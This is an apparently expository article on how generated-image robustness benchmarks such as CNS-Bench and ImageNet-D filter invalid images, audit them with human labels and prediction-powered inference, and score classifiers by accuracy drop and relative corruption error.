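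The two-out-of-four rule also misses some kinds of failure. If the base image shows the wrong animal, the shifted image may match it perfectly, so only the caption scores can detect the mistake. The base images have an image similarity of exactly 1, so the filter can remove them only when both caption scores are low. An image that shows no snow at all should match the class caption and the base image, so it has at most one low score and the filter keeps it. Keeping such images is reasonable at scale 0.5, where the shift should be faint, but at scale 2.5 it makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

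### How well the two filters worked

Dünkel and colleagues tested their filter on the snow and cartoon images they had labelled with the help of human annotators. They compared it with a filter that used only CLIP's text similarity.

| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Four-part filter | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The four-part filter and CLIP alone both remove about 90% of out-of-class images, but the four-part filter also removes 12% of the valid images, compared with 36% for CLIP alone. That is a large improvement for a robustness test because the extra valid images it keeps tend to be the difficult ones.

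The rates also suggest why the combination works. If the CLIP-only filter uses the same plain class caption and threshold as the four-part filter, it removes 36 of every 100 valid images because they score low for that caption. The four-part filter removes only 12 of every 100, so at least 24 of those 36 must have passed all three other tests.

The combination is less impressive at finding invalid images. Dünkel and colleagues chose each threshold so that its score alone would catch more than 90% of the images that didn't show the class. An out-of-class image escapes the combined filter if at least three of the four scores fail to catch it. If the failures were independent and each had a 10% chance, this would happen with probability

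4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

If the four scores missed images independently, the filter would catch 99.6% of out-of-class images. It caught 88%, which is close to the worst result possible with these thresholds. Each score misses at most 10 out-of-class images in 100, so the four together make at most 40 misses. An image escapes only if at least three scores miss it, so at most 13 can escape, and the reported figure is 12. The scores therefore seem to miss largely the same images, and adding another similar score probably wouldn't help much.

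The accuracy column is a poor guide to the quality of a filter. With p for the share of out-of-class images,

accuracy = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

For CLIP alone, this gives 0.65 = 0.90p + 0.64(1 − p), or p = 3.8%. Because the figures are rounded, p could be anything up to about 7.7%. A rule that removed nothing would therefore be at least 92% accurate, which is higher than either filter.

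Given that small share, Dünkel and colleagues probably counted only images labelled "not class" as out-of-class. In their labelled set, 1,621 of 14,830 shifted images (10.9%) weren't clear examples of their class, and the share would be 9.1% even if they included the 2,966 base images as valid. They don't say whether they left out images labelled "partly class" or treated them as valid. If they treated them as valid, some of the four-part filter's false positives are pictures with only a few features of the class, and its false positive rate on clear pictures may differ from 12%.

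The test must also have included the easy images that automatic checks had cleared without human labelling, because 59% of the roughly 2,700 images that people labelled weren't clear examples, far more than 8%. To count as easy, an image needed a CLIP text similarity above 0.24. Most of the valid images that the CLIP filter removed must have been easy ones, since there are too few difficult valid images to make up 36% of the total. If both steps used the same version of CLIP, the filter's threshold was therefore above 0.24. About 10% of ImageNet's validation photographs score below 0.24, so a CLIP filter strict enough to catch 90% of out-of-class images would reject more than a tenth of real photographs.

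Dünkel and colleagues don't mention a separate set of test images, so they may have measured the error rates on the same images they used to choose the thresholds. This should make little difference for snow and cartoon style, because there were only four thresholds and thousands of images. The filter's performance on the other 12 shifts is less certain. A suitable threshold can depend strongly on the shift. In ImageNet*, for example, the shift threshold is 0.124 for bright sunlight and 0.259 for embroidery. A tattoo of a fox might resemble its base image much less than a snowy fox does, and nobody has reported the false positive rate for tattoos.

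### How filter errors change a classifier's score

At scale 2.5, 28.9% of the labelled snow and cartoon images weren't clear examples of their class. Take 1,000 images with that share, so that 711 are valid and 289 are invalid, and assume that the reported error rates apply to them:

| | Valid images kept | Invalid images kept | Invalid share of kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 711 | 289 | 28.9% |
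| CLIP alone | 455 | 29 | 6.0% |
| Four-part filter | 626 | 35 | 5.2% |

The four-part filter keeps slightly more invalid images but ends up with the cleaner set, because it keeps 171 more valid ones.

Now suppose that a classifier gets 84% of the kept valid images right. The 85 valid images that the filter removed are harder, and the classifier gets 50% of those right. It gets none of the invalid images right. Its true accuracy on all 711 valid images is

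(626 × 0.84 + 85 × 0.50) / 711 = 0.799

Its measured accuracy on the filtered set is

(626 × 0.84) / (626 + 35) = 0.796

The two figures are almost identical, although the filter made 120 mistakes. Removing the harder valid images raised the score by about 4 points, and keeping 35 invalid images lowered it by about the same amount.

Dünkel and colleagues show that a ResNet-50 loses about as much accuracy on the images kept by their four-part filter as on the labelled images. Filtering with CLIP alone gave a less close match and a smaller drop. This is evidence that the four-part filter gives a reasonable average score for that classifier. But errors that cancel could also produce a close match, so the result doesn't show that the filter usually keeps and removes the right images.

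CLIP's errors are less likely to cancel because it removes so many valid images. In the same example, if the classifier correctly labeled 60% of the 256 valid images that CLIP removes, its measured accuracy would be 0.857, nearly 6 points too high. This agrees with the smaller accuracy drop that Dünkel and colleagues observed for CLIP.

The balance between the two errors also depends on the shift scale. With t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate, and a and b for the classifier's accuracy on the kept valid and invalid images,

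measured accuracy = ( (1 − p)(1 − f)a + p(1 − t)b ) / ( (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t) )

At scale 1.0, only about 2% of the labelled images weren't clear examples. With the same rates and accuracies as before, the measured accuracy would be 0.838 and the true accuracy would still be 0.799. A classifier whose accuracy doesn't change between scales 1.0 and 2.5 would therefore appear to lose 4 points. The actual error is probably smaller, because shifted images at scale 1.0 still resemble their base images, so the filter should remove fewer of them by mistake. A tester would need separate error rates for each scale to check this, but Dünkel and colleagues don't report them.

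The filter may also affect some classifiers more than others. Removing images with hidden objects raises the score of a classifier that copes badly with them more than that of one that copes well. Comparing results on the labelled images for one ResNet-50 can't rule this out. The filter does reduce the ranking problem that invalid images cause on their own. In the earlier example, a classifier that guesses from backgrounds overtook a better one once invalid images made up more than 13% of the test. At 5.2%, the better classifier stays ahead, although its lead falls from 3 points to just under 2.

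A more informative check would be to run several classifiers on the valid images that the filter wrongly removed. The labelled set already contains such images. If every classifier loses about the same amount of accuracy on them, the filter may distort the absolute scores but should preserve the comparisons between classifiers.

### Keeping a seed only if every scale passes

For each class, shift and seed, Dünkel and colleagues generate a sequence of six images, from the base image to scale 2.5. If the filter removes any of the six as invalid, they exclude the whole sequence when evaluating classifiers.

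Keeping only complete sequences makes the scales comparable, because every scale then uses the same foxes. If the filter removed images one at a time, many difficult foxes would disappear only at the highest scales. The test at scale 2.5 would then contain easier foxes than the test at scale 0.5, and accuracy would seem to fall more slowly than it does. A tester also needs complete sequences to find a classifier's failure point, the first scale at which it fails.

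Filtering removed more than half of the images. Dünkel and colleagues generated 70,000 sequences (420,000 images) and kept 32,028 (192,168 images). That is 46%, or about 23 of the 50 seeds for an average class and shift. Some shifts may have lost far more than others. On average, 13,726 of a shift's 30,000 images remain, but Dünkel and colleagues guarantee only that each shift has at least 5,000.

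Some of the discarded sequences did contain images that no longer showed their class. For snow and cartoon style, between 53% and 71% of the sequences should be valid at scale 2.5, depending on how many of the seeds the team screened out were bad. If those two shifts are typical, and a sequence that is valid at scale 2.5 is usually valid at the lower scales too, the filter discarded between 13% and 36% of the valid sequences. This assumes that every kept sequence is valid, and if some aren't, the filter discarded a larger share.

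False positives add up because a sequence is kept only if all six of its images pass the filter. If the filter removed 12% of valid images independently at every scale, only 0.88⁶, or 46%, of fully valid sequences would survive. This matches the actual yield only by coincidence, because neighbouring images resemble each other and usually pass or fail together. The all-scales rule also helps remove invalid images. If a fox has disappeared at both 2.0 and 2.5, the filter needs to detect this only once to remove both images, so fewer invalid images should remain than expected from the error rates for single images.

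The objects in the surviving sequences remain recognisable under a strong shift, and they are probably easier to recognise at every other scale too. The final benchmark's base images do seem easy, since a ResNet-50 classifies 91% of them correctly, compared with 74% of the ImageNet* images in the earlier test and 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Dünkel and colleagues found that their 100 classes are also easier than the full set of 1,000, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

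Easy images also hide differences between classifiers. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, is nearly 9 points less accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs but only about 1 point less accurate on the filtered base images. At scale 2.5, both are right 72% of the time. Some of these differences might be larger on the sequences that the filter removed.

The benchmark therefore measures how well classifiers recognise objects that Stable Diffusion can draw clearly at every strength of the shift. This probably makes the accuracy drops too small, although leftover invalid images inflate them. A less demanding rule would be better for a tester who cares mostly about mild shifts. To measure the drop at scale 1.0, only the base image and the image at scale 1.0 need to be valid. About 98% of the labelled images were clear examples at scale 1.0, compared with 71% at scale 2.5, so this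 rule could keep over a third more seeds. However, the results at different scales would then come from different sets of images, so the tester couldn't join them into a single curve.

### Testing the same models that choose the images

The filter can favour a classifier that resembles one of its own networks. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class whose caption matches it best. The filter removes images that match the caption for their own class poorly, which CLIP would often misclassify. A classifier that uses DINOv2 features has the same advantage, because the filter also removes images whose DINOv2 features differ most from those of the base image.

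Suppose CLIP is right on 80% of the valid images. If the filter removes half of the images that CLIP gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, CLIP's accuracy on the remaining images is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.88

CLIP gains 8 points without becoming more robust. Another classifier with 80% accuracy would gain nothing if its errors were unrelated to CLIP's similarity scores. The real effect should be smaller because the filter removes an image only when two scores are low.

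Dünkel and colleagues recognised the general problem and chose networks not trained to predict ImageNet's labels, which avoids directly favouring ordinary ImageNet classifiers such as the ResNets. But 15 of the 42 classifiers in their table of accuracies use CLIP or DINOv2 networks. Classifiers from these two families also have the ten best results on the paper's summary measure of how many errors the shifts add, relative to AlexNet, an older network.

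Those models may really be more robust. Their developers trained them on much larger and more varied collections of images than ImageNet, so good results on drawings or snow would not be surprising. The families don't always do well, either. CLIP's ResNet-50 loses 14 points at scale 2.5, more than many ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose.

A comparison within the CLIP family gives stronger evidence of a possible bias. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are CLIP models of similar size, and both have 87% accuracy on the base images. At scale 2.5, ViT-B/16 loses 6 points and ViT-B/32 loses 10, while the much larger ViT-L/14 loses 5. Dünkel and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to compute text similarities when they prepared the labelled set. If they also used it in the final filter, ViT-B/16 should benefit most. The pattern doesn't prove a bias, because ViT-B/16 also divides images into smaller patches and is more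 accurate on ordinary photographs, but it is enough to make a close ranking between CLIP and other families unreliable.

Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge in their dataset description that the pretrained filter models may contribute to biases, but they don't measure the effect. A tester could measure it by filtering the images again without CLIP when scoring CLIP models, and without DINOv2 when scoring DINOv2 models. If the rankings stay the same, the overlap between filter models and tested models probably doesn't matter much. Human labels would be a cleaner test, at least for snow and cartoon style.

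### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can apply criteria that are hard to express as a similarity threshold. *BlendFusion* (Venkatesh and Velury, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to check rendered views of 3D scenes. The model had to answer "GOOD" or "BAD" for each picture and give a short factual reason. A good picture had to show an object or scene that the model could clearly name. The instructions also listed reasons for rejection, such as broken geometry, poor visibility and extreme close-ups.

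Venkatesh and Velury first used checks that needed less compute to remove pictures that didn't contain the intended object, were too dark or had almost no detail. These checks left 17,332 of the 51,264 renders. The vision-language model then accepted 11,224 of those, or 65%. The share varied from 32% for a barbershop to 86% for a city square. Venkatesh and Velury don't report how often people agreed with the model, so these figures measure the filter's strictness but not its accuracy.

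Similar methods have worked well when the question had a clear answer. In *SUB*, for example, people confirmed 98.9% of the birds' attributes. That figure covers only images that the question-answering model had accepted, so it is comparable to the share of valid images after filtering and doesn't show how many valid images the model rejected. Deciding whether a bird's crown is yellow is also much easier than deciding whether a half-buried shape is still a fox.

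The instructions in *BlendFusion* would need major changes to suit a robustness test. Venkatesh and Velury were collecting training data for image generators, so they wanted pictures that were easy to caption and told the model to be strict and reject any picture it could describe only vaguely. Losing some difficult pictures does little harm to training data, but a robustness test needs them. The instructions allow natural occlusion as long as the picture is easy to caption, but a fox in a blizzard might not be.

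For a robustness test, asking a vision-language model separate questions about the class, the shift and any generation errors would be more useful than asking for a single verdict. The tester could then remove a fox with five legs without also removing one whose legs are hidden behind a snowdrift. Separate answers would also catch images that lack the intended shift, which the four-part filter usually keeps. A model may be biased towards answering yes when asked whether a picture contains a fox. Asking it to name the animal first would reduce this risk, but the filter might then reject valid images that the model misidentifies for the same reasons as a classifier. Many vision-language models also use image encoders similar to CLIP's, so the circularity problem remains.

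Venkatesh and Velury also remove near-duplicates, which the filters in ImageNet* and CNS-Bench don't address. From the 11,224 accepted images, they first drop those that match their automatic captions poorly or score low for visual appeal. They then compute a DINOv2 vector for each remaining image and repeatedly select the image furthest from those already selected, until they have a varied set of 7,500. This kind of selection is risky for testing because a badly distorted image is often far from all the others and would be selected early. It would also change how common each kind of image is in the test. Removing only near-identical images would be safer.

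A vision-language model seems the most promising replacement for the two captions, mainly because it can distinguish a hidden object from a missing one. Testers can compare it with the existing filter by running it on the labelled CNS-Bench images. It would need to catch at least 88% of the out-of-class images while removing fewer than 12% of the valid ones, and it should do so at scale 2.5 as well as on average.

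## Checking the filter and the test set by hand

To compare two filters, a tester needs images that people have already judged. People can also check the finished test set to estimate how many invalid images the filter missed. Both results depend on which images people see, what question they answer and how the tester combines their answers.

### Three labelling protocols

| | CNS-Bench | ImageNet* | ImageNet-D |
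|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 14 graduate students | Mechanical Turk workers | graduate students, then 679 Mechanical Turk workers |
| People per image | 2 | 5 | 10 for a sample |
| Task | choose one of three answers | mark the matching images in a grid of 48 | answer two yes/no questions |
| Control images | none reported | real ImageNet photographs | clear matches, clear mismatches and repeats |

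For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues started with 24,000 snow and cartoon images. About 18,000 remained after they dropped the seeds with poor base images. They then set aside an image as "easy" if a DINOv2 classifier and at least one of three others (ResNet-50, DeiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16) gave the expected label, and if its CLIP similarity to its class caption was high enough. This left about 2,700 images for people to label.

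Each annotator chose "class", "partial class properties" or "not class". The team combined each pair of answers as follows:

| | Other annotator: class | Other annotator: partial | Other annotator: not class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class** | in class | in class | out of class |
| **Partial** | in class | partly in class | out of class |
| **Not class** | out of class | out of class | out of class |

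A single "not class" vote removes an image, so few invalid images get through, but one careless answer can remove a valid one. If, for example, each annotator independently misses 20% of invalid images and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, the pair misses only 4% of the invalid images but rejects 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of the valid ones. Dünkel and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so the real error rates are unknown.

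The labels also show that, when the shift is weak, a classifier's mistake is poor evidence that an image fails to show its class. At scale 0.5, people judged 26 of the 37 difficult images (70%) to be clear examples of their class, compared with 31% at scale 2.5.

The main weakness is that Dünkel and colleagues used ImageNet-trained classifiers to help decide which images nobody needed to check. They kept such classifiers out of the final filter to reduce bias, but the labelled set they used to test the filter still depends on them. If the classifiers label a picture of empty blue water "hammerhead", and its CLIP similarity to the caption is high enough, the picture counts as a valid hammerhead. About 12,100 shifted images received their labels without any person seeing them. If 1% of those were invalid, the labelled set would contain about 120 undetected failures. That is few compared with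 the 1,621 images that people didn't accept as clear examples, but these failures would raise the score of a classifier that guesses from the background.

Checking a random sample of the easy images would have been a quick safeguard. If people had looked at 300 and found no invalid ones, Dünkel and colleagues could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the easy images were invalid.

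Vendrow and colleagues gave crowdworkers a faster task. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with one label and marked every image that matched it. The label was either a class, such as "golden retriever", or a shift, such as "on the beach". Five workers saw each grid, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who marked it. The images came from ImageNet*, the Bing search engine and LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, with real ImageNet photographs as a control. Workers overlook images and may not know what an Afghan hound looks like, so a tester should compare the selection frequency of generated images with that of real photographs, not with a perfect score of 1.

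Workers selected the ImageNet* images more often than the Bing images in both tasks. The LAION images showed the requested shift about as often as the ImageNet* images, but were more likely to lack the object. These results are good evidence for comparing sources of images, but less useful for estimating how many images are invalid. An average selection frequency of 0.8 could mean that four of the five workers selected every image, or that all five selected the same 80% of the images and nobody selected the rest.

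*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a test set of generated objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, has the most careful quality control. Graduate students labelled the images first. Crowdworkers then practised on two examples before judging up to 20 images per task. For each image, they answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as the named object.

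Each task included a clear picture of the named object, a picture of something else (such as a ladle for "chair") and images that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the responses of workers who rejected the clear picture, accepted the wrong object or gave different answers to a repeated image. The remaining 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement on a sample of the images.

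Zhang and colleagues don't define agreement precisely, so that figure doesn't mean that 9% of the images are invalid. If agreement is the share of individual answers that accept the label, most workers may still have accepted every image. The question about use also makes the standard more lenient. A worker could accept a stool labelled "chair" because people can sit on it, although a classifier that answers "stool" has made no real mistake.

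### Why hard images need human checks

Human checks matter more for ImageNet-D than for a random set of generated images because Zhang and colleagues selected images that classifiers get wrong. They used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for example "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the images with varied backgrounds, so most were too easy for a demanding test.

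Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only images that four "surrogate" models all misclassified. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same model at a higher resolution, and a ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. They expected new models to misclassify these images too. In trials with one to eight surrogates, each additional surrogate lowered the accuracy of three models not used in the selection, but the effect became smaller after four.

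This selection finds the generator's mistakes as well as the classifiers'. CLIP was wrong on 4.21% of the background images. If 2% of all the background images were invalid and CLIP misclassified all of those, they would make up 2 / 4.21, or 48%, of its apparent failures. More generally, let p be the share of invalid images before selection and h the share of valid images that all the surrogates misclassify. If the surrogates also misclassify every invalid image, then

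invalid share after selection = p / ( p + (1 − p)h )

With CLIP alone, h is about 2.3% in this example. If adding three more surrogates reduced h to 1%, the invalid share would rise from 48% to 67%. Each new surrogate removes valid images that it recognises but few or no images in which the object is missing, so the test becomes less reliable as it becomes harder.

Only people, or an automatic judge that people have checked, can tell a difficult image from a mislabeled one. Testing the images on new classifiers can't reveal wrong labels, because a new classifier will also fail to find a backpack that isn't there.

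After the human checks, 4,835 images remained: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials. A ResNet-101 classifies 12.6% of them correctly, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. If the human labels are right, nearly all of these errors are real, and a developer can study them to learn what causes them.

The low score doesn't measure the classifier's average accuracy on unusual backgrounds. To test the effect of selection, Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP's ViT-B/16, which wasn't a surrogate, classified 11.1% of the selected photographs correctly, compared with 21.9% of the images in ImageNet-D. Selecting shared failures can therefore sharply lower accuracy even without unusual backgrounds.

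The 4,835 hard images selected were also rare. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned another classifier on 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If both sets came from the same collection, the hard images made up at most about 4% of it.

Comparisons between models also need care. The four surrogates score zero by construction. Three of them are CLIP models, so the selection probably lowers other CLIP models' scores the most and may understate CLIP's lead over ordinary classifiers. The chatbots LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 had an easier task because they chose between only two answers, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 favoured most. LLaVa's 49.65% is therefore about chance, although it looks much better than ResNet-101's 12.6%.

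### Three invalid images in 300

For a final human audit of CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues drew 300 images at random from the filtered benchmark. Seven people with different professions checked them, two per image, and found three out-of-class images, or 1%. The paper reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, although the usual formula gives almost 0.6.

A 95% interval is more informative. The simplest method takes about two standard errors on each side, which gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of images and z = 1.96, it is

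( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 3 out of 300, this gives 0.3% to 2.9%. The full benchmark has 192,168 images, so it probably contains about 650 to 5,600 out-of-class images. Even the upper limit is low enough for many purposes, and the audit is good evidence that the filter works well overall.

A random sample of 300 images gives much less information about the strongest shifts. The benchmark has the same number of images at each of its six scales, so the sample should contain about 50 from each. One of these groups is the base images, which have no shift that could have destroyed the class. If the true share of invalid images were zero up to scale 1.0, 0.5% at 1.5, 1% at 2.0 and 4.5% at 2.5, the average would still be 1%.

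At scale 2.5, CLIP's ViT-L/14 loses only 5 points of accuracy. If 4.5% of the images at that scale were invalid, they could account for about 4 of those points.

Dünkel and colleagues don't report the scales of the three images. If all three came from scale 2.5, the rate at that scale would be 3 in 50, or 6%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 16%. If none did, the rate would be 0 in 50, but the interval would still reach about 7%. To measure a rate of around 5% to within 2 points, a tester needs roughly 450 images from that scale.

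The audit's 1% figure covers out-of-class images, so it may not include images that show the class only in part. The audit also can't measure how many valid images the filter removed, because people saw only the images it kept.

### Auditing kept and removed images

A better audit covers both sides of the filter at every scale. A tester can carry it out in five steps:

1. Record how many images the filter kept and removed at each scale.
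2. Draw a separate random sample from each of these groups, with no more than one image per seed and class, because images from the same sequence resemble each other.
3. Add control images, then shuffle everything and hide the scale, the filter's decision and the classifiers' answers.
4. Have at least two people label each image independently, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Weight each group's results by its true size.

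Hiding the classifiers' answers from labellers is important, because a labeller who knows that every classifier called a picture "rock" may find the fox in it less obvious and reject a valid image.

Human labellers and vision-language models should both judge the class, the shift and any generation errors separately. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) recorded faults separately by severity in *MM-SCALE*, a benchmark of moral judgement with generated pictures. They found minor distortions in 9% of the images they audited, lighting or texture problems in 4% and severe artefacts in 2%, and excluded only the images with severe artefacts. A single rate for faulty images would not have distinguished a slightly odd hand from an unreadable scene.

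The weighting in step 5 can change the result completely. Suppose a filter keeps 9,000 of 10,000 images at one scale and removes 1,000, and people label 200 from each group:

| | Images | Labelled | Invalid in sample | Estimated invalid | Estimated valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 | 8,820 |
| Removed | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 | 400 |

The filter removed about 600 of 780 invalid images, a true positive rate of 77%. It also removed about 400 of 9,220 valid ones, a false positive rate of 4.3%. Without weighting, the tester would calculate a true positive rate of 120 / 124, or 97%, and a false positive rate of 80 / 276, or 29%. Both would be far too high, because the sample contains one in five of the removed images but only one in 45 of the kept ones.

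The example also shows where more labels would help. The true positive rate depends heavily on the four invalid images found among those that the filter kept. Their 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, which corresponds to a true positive rate anywhere between about 57% and 90%, even if the 60% is exact. To estimate the total number of invalid images as precisely as possible, the tester should divide the labels in proportion to

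group size × √( p(1 − p) )

where p is the group's invalid share. This would assign about 72% of the labels to the kept images. The tester doesn't know p in advance, but a small pilot sample gives a good enough estimate.

An outsider can't easily check the CNS-Bench filter by hand, because Dünkel and colleagues did not release all the images they removed. But they published the sliders and the settings for each image in the benchmark, so another team could probably regenerate much of the missing half.

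### Combining human labels with automatic ones

Checking images by hand is slow, and Dünkel and colleagues note that it doesn't scale well. A full audit of 14 shifts at five strengths, with 400 labels for each combination, would need 28,000 labels. An automatic judge, such as a vision-language model, can label every image but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure those mistakes and correct the automatic result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for many kinds of scientific data. Its simplest form is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

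Let Y be 1 if people find an image invalid and 0 otherwise, and let f be the automatic judge's answer in the same form. People label n images, and only the judge labels another N. The estimated invalid share is

θ = (average of f over the N images) − (average of f − Y over the n images)

The average of f over the N images is precise but may be biased. The average of f − Y estimates that bias. The 95% interval is

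θ ± 1.96 √( σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose a tester has 10,400 images at scale 2.5, and people label a random 400 of them:

| | People: invalid | People: valid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: invalid | 36 | 10 |
| Judge: valid | 24 | 330 |

The judge labels 46 of these 400 images invalid (11.5%), while people label 60 invalid (15%), so the judge's estimate is 3.5 points too low. It labels 12% of the other 10,000 images invalid, and adding 3.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 15.5%.

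For the interval, the judge and the people disagree on 34 images, so σ²(f − Y) = 34/400 − 0.035² = 0.084. The judge's own variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. The margin of error is

1.96 √( 0.084/400 + 0.106/10,000 ) = 0.029

The three possible estimates are:

| Labels used | Invalid share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 12.0% | ± 0.6 points |
| People only | 15.0% | ± 3.5 points |
| Both | 15.5% | ± 2.9 points |

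The judge's estimate looks the most precise, but its margin of error accounts only for chance variation, not for bias. Combining the judge's labels with the 400 human labels is as good as having about 580 human labels. The gain is useful but modest because this judge misses 24 of the 60 invalid images.

A poor judge can even make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, avoid this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

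θ = λ × (average of f over the N images) + (average of Y − λf over the n images)

The formula uses only the human labels at λ = 0 and is the same as before at λ = 1. The best λ depends on how closely f follows Y, and the tester can calculate it from the data. In the example, it is about 0.7, which reduces the margin from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

Boyeau and colleagues used the method to estimate classifier accuracy. They treated a small part of ImageNet's validation set as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, and used each classifier's confidence in its own answer as the automatic prediction of whether that answer was right. For five ResNets, the estimates were about as precise as they would have been with 50% more labels. With a tuned λ, the estimated rankings were also much closer to the true ones. The "synthetic data" in the paper's subtitle are machine-made labels for real photographs, not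 generated images, but the same calculation works for either. Classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, which would reduce the gain on shifted images but wouldn't bias the result, because the human labels correct for it.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for that guarantee. The most important here is that the labelled images must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. The 2,700 hand-labelled CNS-Bench images don't meet this condition, because they were selected, using classifiers, for being difficult, and a judge probably makes more mistakes on them than on the rest. A tester who samples different groups at different rates, as in the audit above, can apply the method within each group and then weight the results.

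The tester must also tune the judge on separate data. If the same 400 labels are used to choose the judge's threshold and measure its errors, the judge will look better than it is. Song and colleagues use an example with house prices to show that such "double-dipping" makes confidence intervals too narrow. Setting aside half the labels for tuning solves the problem and gives a wider interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty.

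If annotators skip pictures they can't make out, the skipped pictures are more likely to be invalid, so the estimated share of invalid pictures will be too low, with or without a judge. No formula can correct for labels that are missing for this reason. An audit should therefore offer "can't tell" as an answer and count how often annotators choose it.

Within these limits, the statistical case for the method is strong. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) finds that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while an earlier way of correcting machine predictions needs very strong assumptions. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that estimates from synthetic data alone were largely biased in tests on text data, so even a good automatic judge needs some human labels.

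A sensible plan for a new benchmark is to have people label a few hundred randomly chosen images at the strongest scale, where failures are most common, and check how often the judge disagrees with them. If disagreements are rare, the tester can use far fewer human labels per shift than a purely manual audit would need. If the judge is often wrong, the money is better spent on human labels or a better judge than on running the same judge over more images.

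## Scoring classifiers and reading the results

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly, calculated separately for each shift and scale. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on CNS-Bench and summarized the results with three main measures. The choice of measure matters because two of the three can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

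### Accuracy drop

The accuracy drop at scale s is the accuracy on base images minus the accuracy at that scale:

D(s) = a(0) − a(s)

Here are the accuracies of two of the classifiers, averaged over all 14 shifts. ResNet-50 is the older standard network from earlier examples, and ConvNeXt-B is a modern network of the same general kind.

| Shift scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Sum of drops |
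|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | |
| ResNet-50, drop | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| ConvNeXt-B, accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | |
| ConvNeXt-B, drop | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Measuring the drop from base accuracy cancels some of the effects peculiar to the test set. When Dünkel and colleagues repeated the snow and cartoon tests with all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100, a ResNet-50 was less accurate on the base images, but its drops in accuracy were about the same.

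The subtraction also removes information about how accurate the classifier is. The accuracy of ConvNeXt V2-Huge, a larger successor of ConvNeXt-B, falls from 0.94 to 0.84 at scale 2.5, while that of CLIP's ViT-L/14 falls from 0.87 to 0.82. ViT-L/14 has the smaller drop but is less accurate at all six scales. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing the classifier that gives the most correct answers in heavy snow.

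An average drop needs a note on which images it includes. The drops for ResNet-50 sum to 0.39, and the published average is 0.06, which matches 0.39 / 6 but not 0.39 / 5, so it seems to include the base images, whose drop is always zero. The average over only the shifted images is a fifth higher.

### Relative corruption error

The relative corruption error compares a classifier's summed drops with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With E for the error rate (1 minus accuracy), the score for one shift is

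relative error = Σₛ ( E(s) − E(0) ) / Σₛ ( E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0) )

A score of 1 means the classifier lost as much accuracy as AlexNet did, and lower scores are better. The numerator is 0.39 for ResNet-50 and 0.27 for ConvNeXt-B. If AlexNet's errors rose by a total of 0.40, for example, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.68. The published scores, 0.945 and 0.686, differ slightly because the table's accuracies are rounded and because Dünkel and colleagues calculate the score separately for each shift before averaging.

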